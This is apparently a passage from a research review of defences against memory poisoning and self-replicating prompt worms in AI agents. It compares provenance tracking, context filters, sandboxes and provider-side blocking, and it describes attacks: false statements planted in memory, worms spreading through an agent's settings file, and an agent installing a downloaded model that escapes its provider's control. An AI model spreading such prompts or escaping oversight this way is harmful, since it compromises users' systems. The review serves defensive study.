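A rule that restricts an agent after it reads anything untrusted will block a lot of legitimate work. For example, an assistant that pays bills could be stopped from paying a genuine invoice because a stranger's email is also in its context. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) is meant to be more selective. It records which earlier texts each memory came from and blocks a sensitive action only if the memory behind it descends from an untrusted source.

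In scripted tests, this defence stopped all three kinds of attack on an agent's memory, each of which succeeded when there was no defence. Simply signing each memory to prove who wrote it stopped only one. When an agent summarises a malicious document, the summary carries the agent's genuine signature, and the record that it came from that document is lost.

The researchers also measured how much the software disrupted normal use. It blocked none of four harmless tasks and added less than a thousandth of a second to most operations. A harder test had 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together.

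| Defence | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|
| Blocks sensitive actions whenever untrusted text is present | 0 of 13 |
| Checks the source of each detail, such as a payment's recipient | 9 of 13 |

The first defence was a simple stand-in for defences like Zha and Wang's. It overstates the disruption they cause if users can approve a blocked action, though approvals take time. The second defence used none of the details the attacker had supplied, and in some cases replaced them with details from a trusted source.

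Tests with live models were small. In one, an agent running GPT-5.3 Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it. With so few trials, the true rate with the defence could be as high as 16%.

The records can also be incomplete. If an agent writes a memory without noting its source, the software trusts it by default. A stricter setting closes this gap but also blocks some reminders users wrote themselves. When an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, the software can lose track of an outside source after several rounds. Ouyang and Hou tested whether malicious text led to a harmful action, not whether it spread, but the defence should hinder spread if the operator counts sending messages as a sensitive action.

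Simpler checks on memory did badly in another test. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. But it accepted all 360 false statements that attackers planted, because they contained no instructions for it to detect. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the system's accuracy on a memory test from 85% to 30%. Giving preference to memories from trusted sources did not measurably help.

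A self-replicating prompt is easier to detect than a false statement because it must be copied to spread, and the detector proposed against Morris II checked for this copying.

### Which measures stop which kind of replication

No single measure covers all three kinds of self-replication.

| What the defender controls | Self-replicating prompt | Self-replicating agent | Inherited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
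| Text entering the context | Can stop it on every channel | Little effect once it runs its own software | Can stop it, if the check covers the agent's own notes |
| Writing to lasting storage | Stops prompts that need to be stored | Little effect on a machine it fully controls | Can stop it, if files are covered as well as memory |
| Agent's permissions | Can stop it from being sent on | Can prevent the first break-in | Limits the harm |
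| Outbound network access | Stops copies sent to unapproved addresses | Can confine it to part of a network | No effect if the next session runs on the same system |
| Model provider | Can stop it on that provider's models | No effect on a downloaded model | Can stop it, if the provider recognises it |

A self-replicating agent escapes most of these controls because it brings its own software. The rules that Zha and Wang propose work only if the platform enforces them, and an agent that has taken over a machine can run software without them. Defenders then have to rely on ordinary security, such as patches, segmented networks and limits on which machines can connect.

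Network limits may work better against an agent than against Nimda, because the agent depends more on the network. On most machines in the Toronto experiment, the worm could not run its model locally and had to send requests to another machine. Blocking those requests would have stopped these copies from planning, unless they found another way to reach a model. Blocking large downloads would also hinder an agent that fetches its weights from a public site.

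For prompt-based worms, AgentWorm gives the best evidence that several channels can share one weak point. All three of the worm's routes required getting its text into the agent's settings file, so the sandbox stopped all three. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's overall success only from 65% to 55%, even less than the strictest written warnings did. Zhang and colleagues found that when a warning failed, it was usually because the model read it in the same file as the worm's instructions and gave both equal authority.

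The sandbox might not stop a prompt that an agent passes on immediately, as happened in Zha and Wang's test without file writing. It could also discard notes that the agent was supposed to keep.

Cleaning infected agents also works on every channel, but it may have to be very quick. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if each infected agent contacted five others per cycle and owners cleaned half of all infected agents every cycle, between 37% and 58% of agents would still be infected in the long run, depending on the model. With only one contact per cycle, the infection would die out.

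### What a model provider can shut off

Most agents that use a commercial model send their whole context to the company that runs it. That company could therefore notice the same suspicious text reaching many customers, which no single customer could do. It could then refuse requests containing the text or suspend the infected agents, whichever channel the text had spread through.

A provider could block the prompt only in agents that use its models. Suppose R is 2, all agents mix freely, and a provider that runs 60% of them blocks the prompt completely. R among the rest then falls to 0.8, and the outbreak ends. If R started at 3, it would fall only to 1.2, and the prompt could keep spreading among agents that use other models.

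A provider also has to avoid cutting off the wrong customers. An agent that receives an infected email may ignore it, and suspending the customer's account could stop a business from working. Refusing only the requests that contain the infectious text would do less damage, but the provider would have to recognise paraphrased copies.

No provider is involved when an agent runs a downloaded model on captured hardware, so the Toronto researchers argue that AI companies' safeguards could not stop their worm. Some attacks use both hosted and downloaded models. In Palisade's tests, Anthropic could have shut off Claude while it was breaking into the first server, but it could not have shut off the copy of Qwen that Claude installed there.

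Decisions about releasing models therefore affect how much a provider can do later. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents how much the risk of destructive worms would fall if companies kept capable models on their own servers, with safeguards, instead of letting anyone download them. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected a reduction, but individual estimates of its size varied widely. Respondents thought the safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders a model four months before its public release, and several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

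### Partial adoption and different operators

Even a perfect host-level defense protects only the hosts that have it. Twycross and Williamson measured the effect of partial adoption by releasing Nimda on a network of 16 machines.

| Machines with the throttle | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | Nimda infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes |
| 25% or 50% | Little change |
| 75% | Nimda infected about half in the same time, and not all 16 after 70 minutes |
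| All | Nimda did not spread |

Nobody cleaned the machines during the test, so even a few without the throttle could go on infecting others indefinitely. The throttle protected other machines but did not keep the machine it ran on from catching the worm, so an owner had little selfish reason to install it. A check on what enters an agent's context protects the agent's own user, so a company gains from it even if no other company has one.

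Which networks filter a worm can matter more than how many do. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a worm like Code Red I infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered it within two hours. When only the 40 largest Internet providers did so, it infected less than 5%, because most traffic crossed their networks. Small gaps in coverage still mattered against faster worms. Filtering by the 100 largest providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but a worm ten times as fast as Code Red I infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted.

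For self-replicating prompts, the nearest equivalents to those large providers are the companies that run popular models and the developers of agent platforms. A developer can protect many users at once by changing a default setting, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn its sandbox on unless the owner opts out. Owners may still switch off a protection that gets in their way. The researchers also found 14 public reports of faults in OpenClaw's system for approving commands. In one case, permanently approving a single harmless command let the agent run any command without asking.
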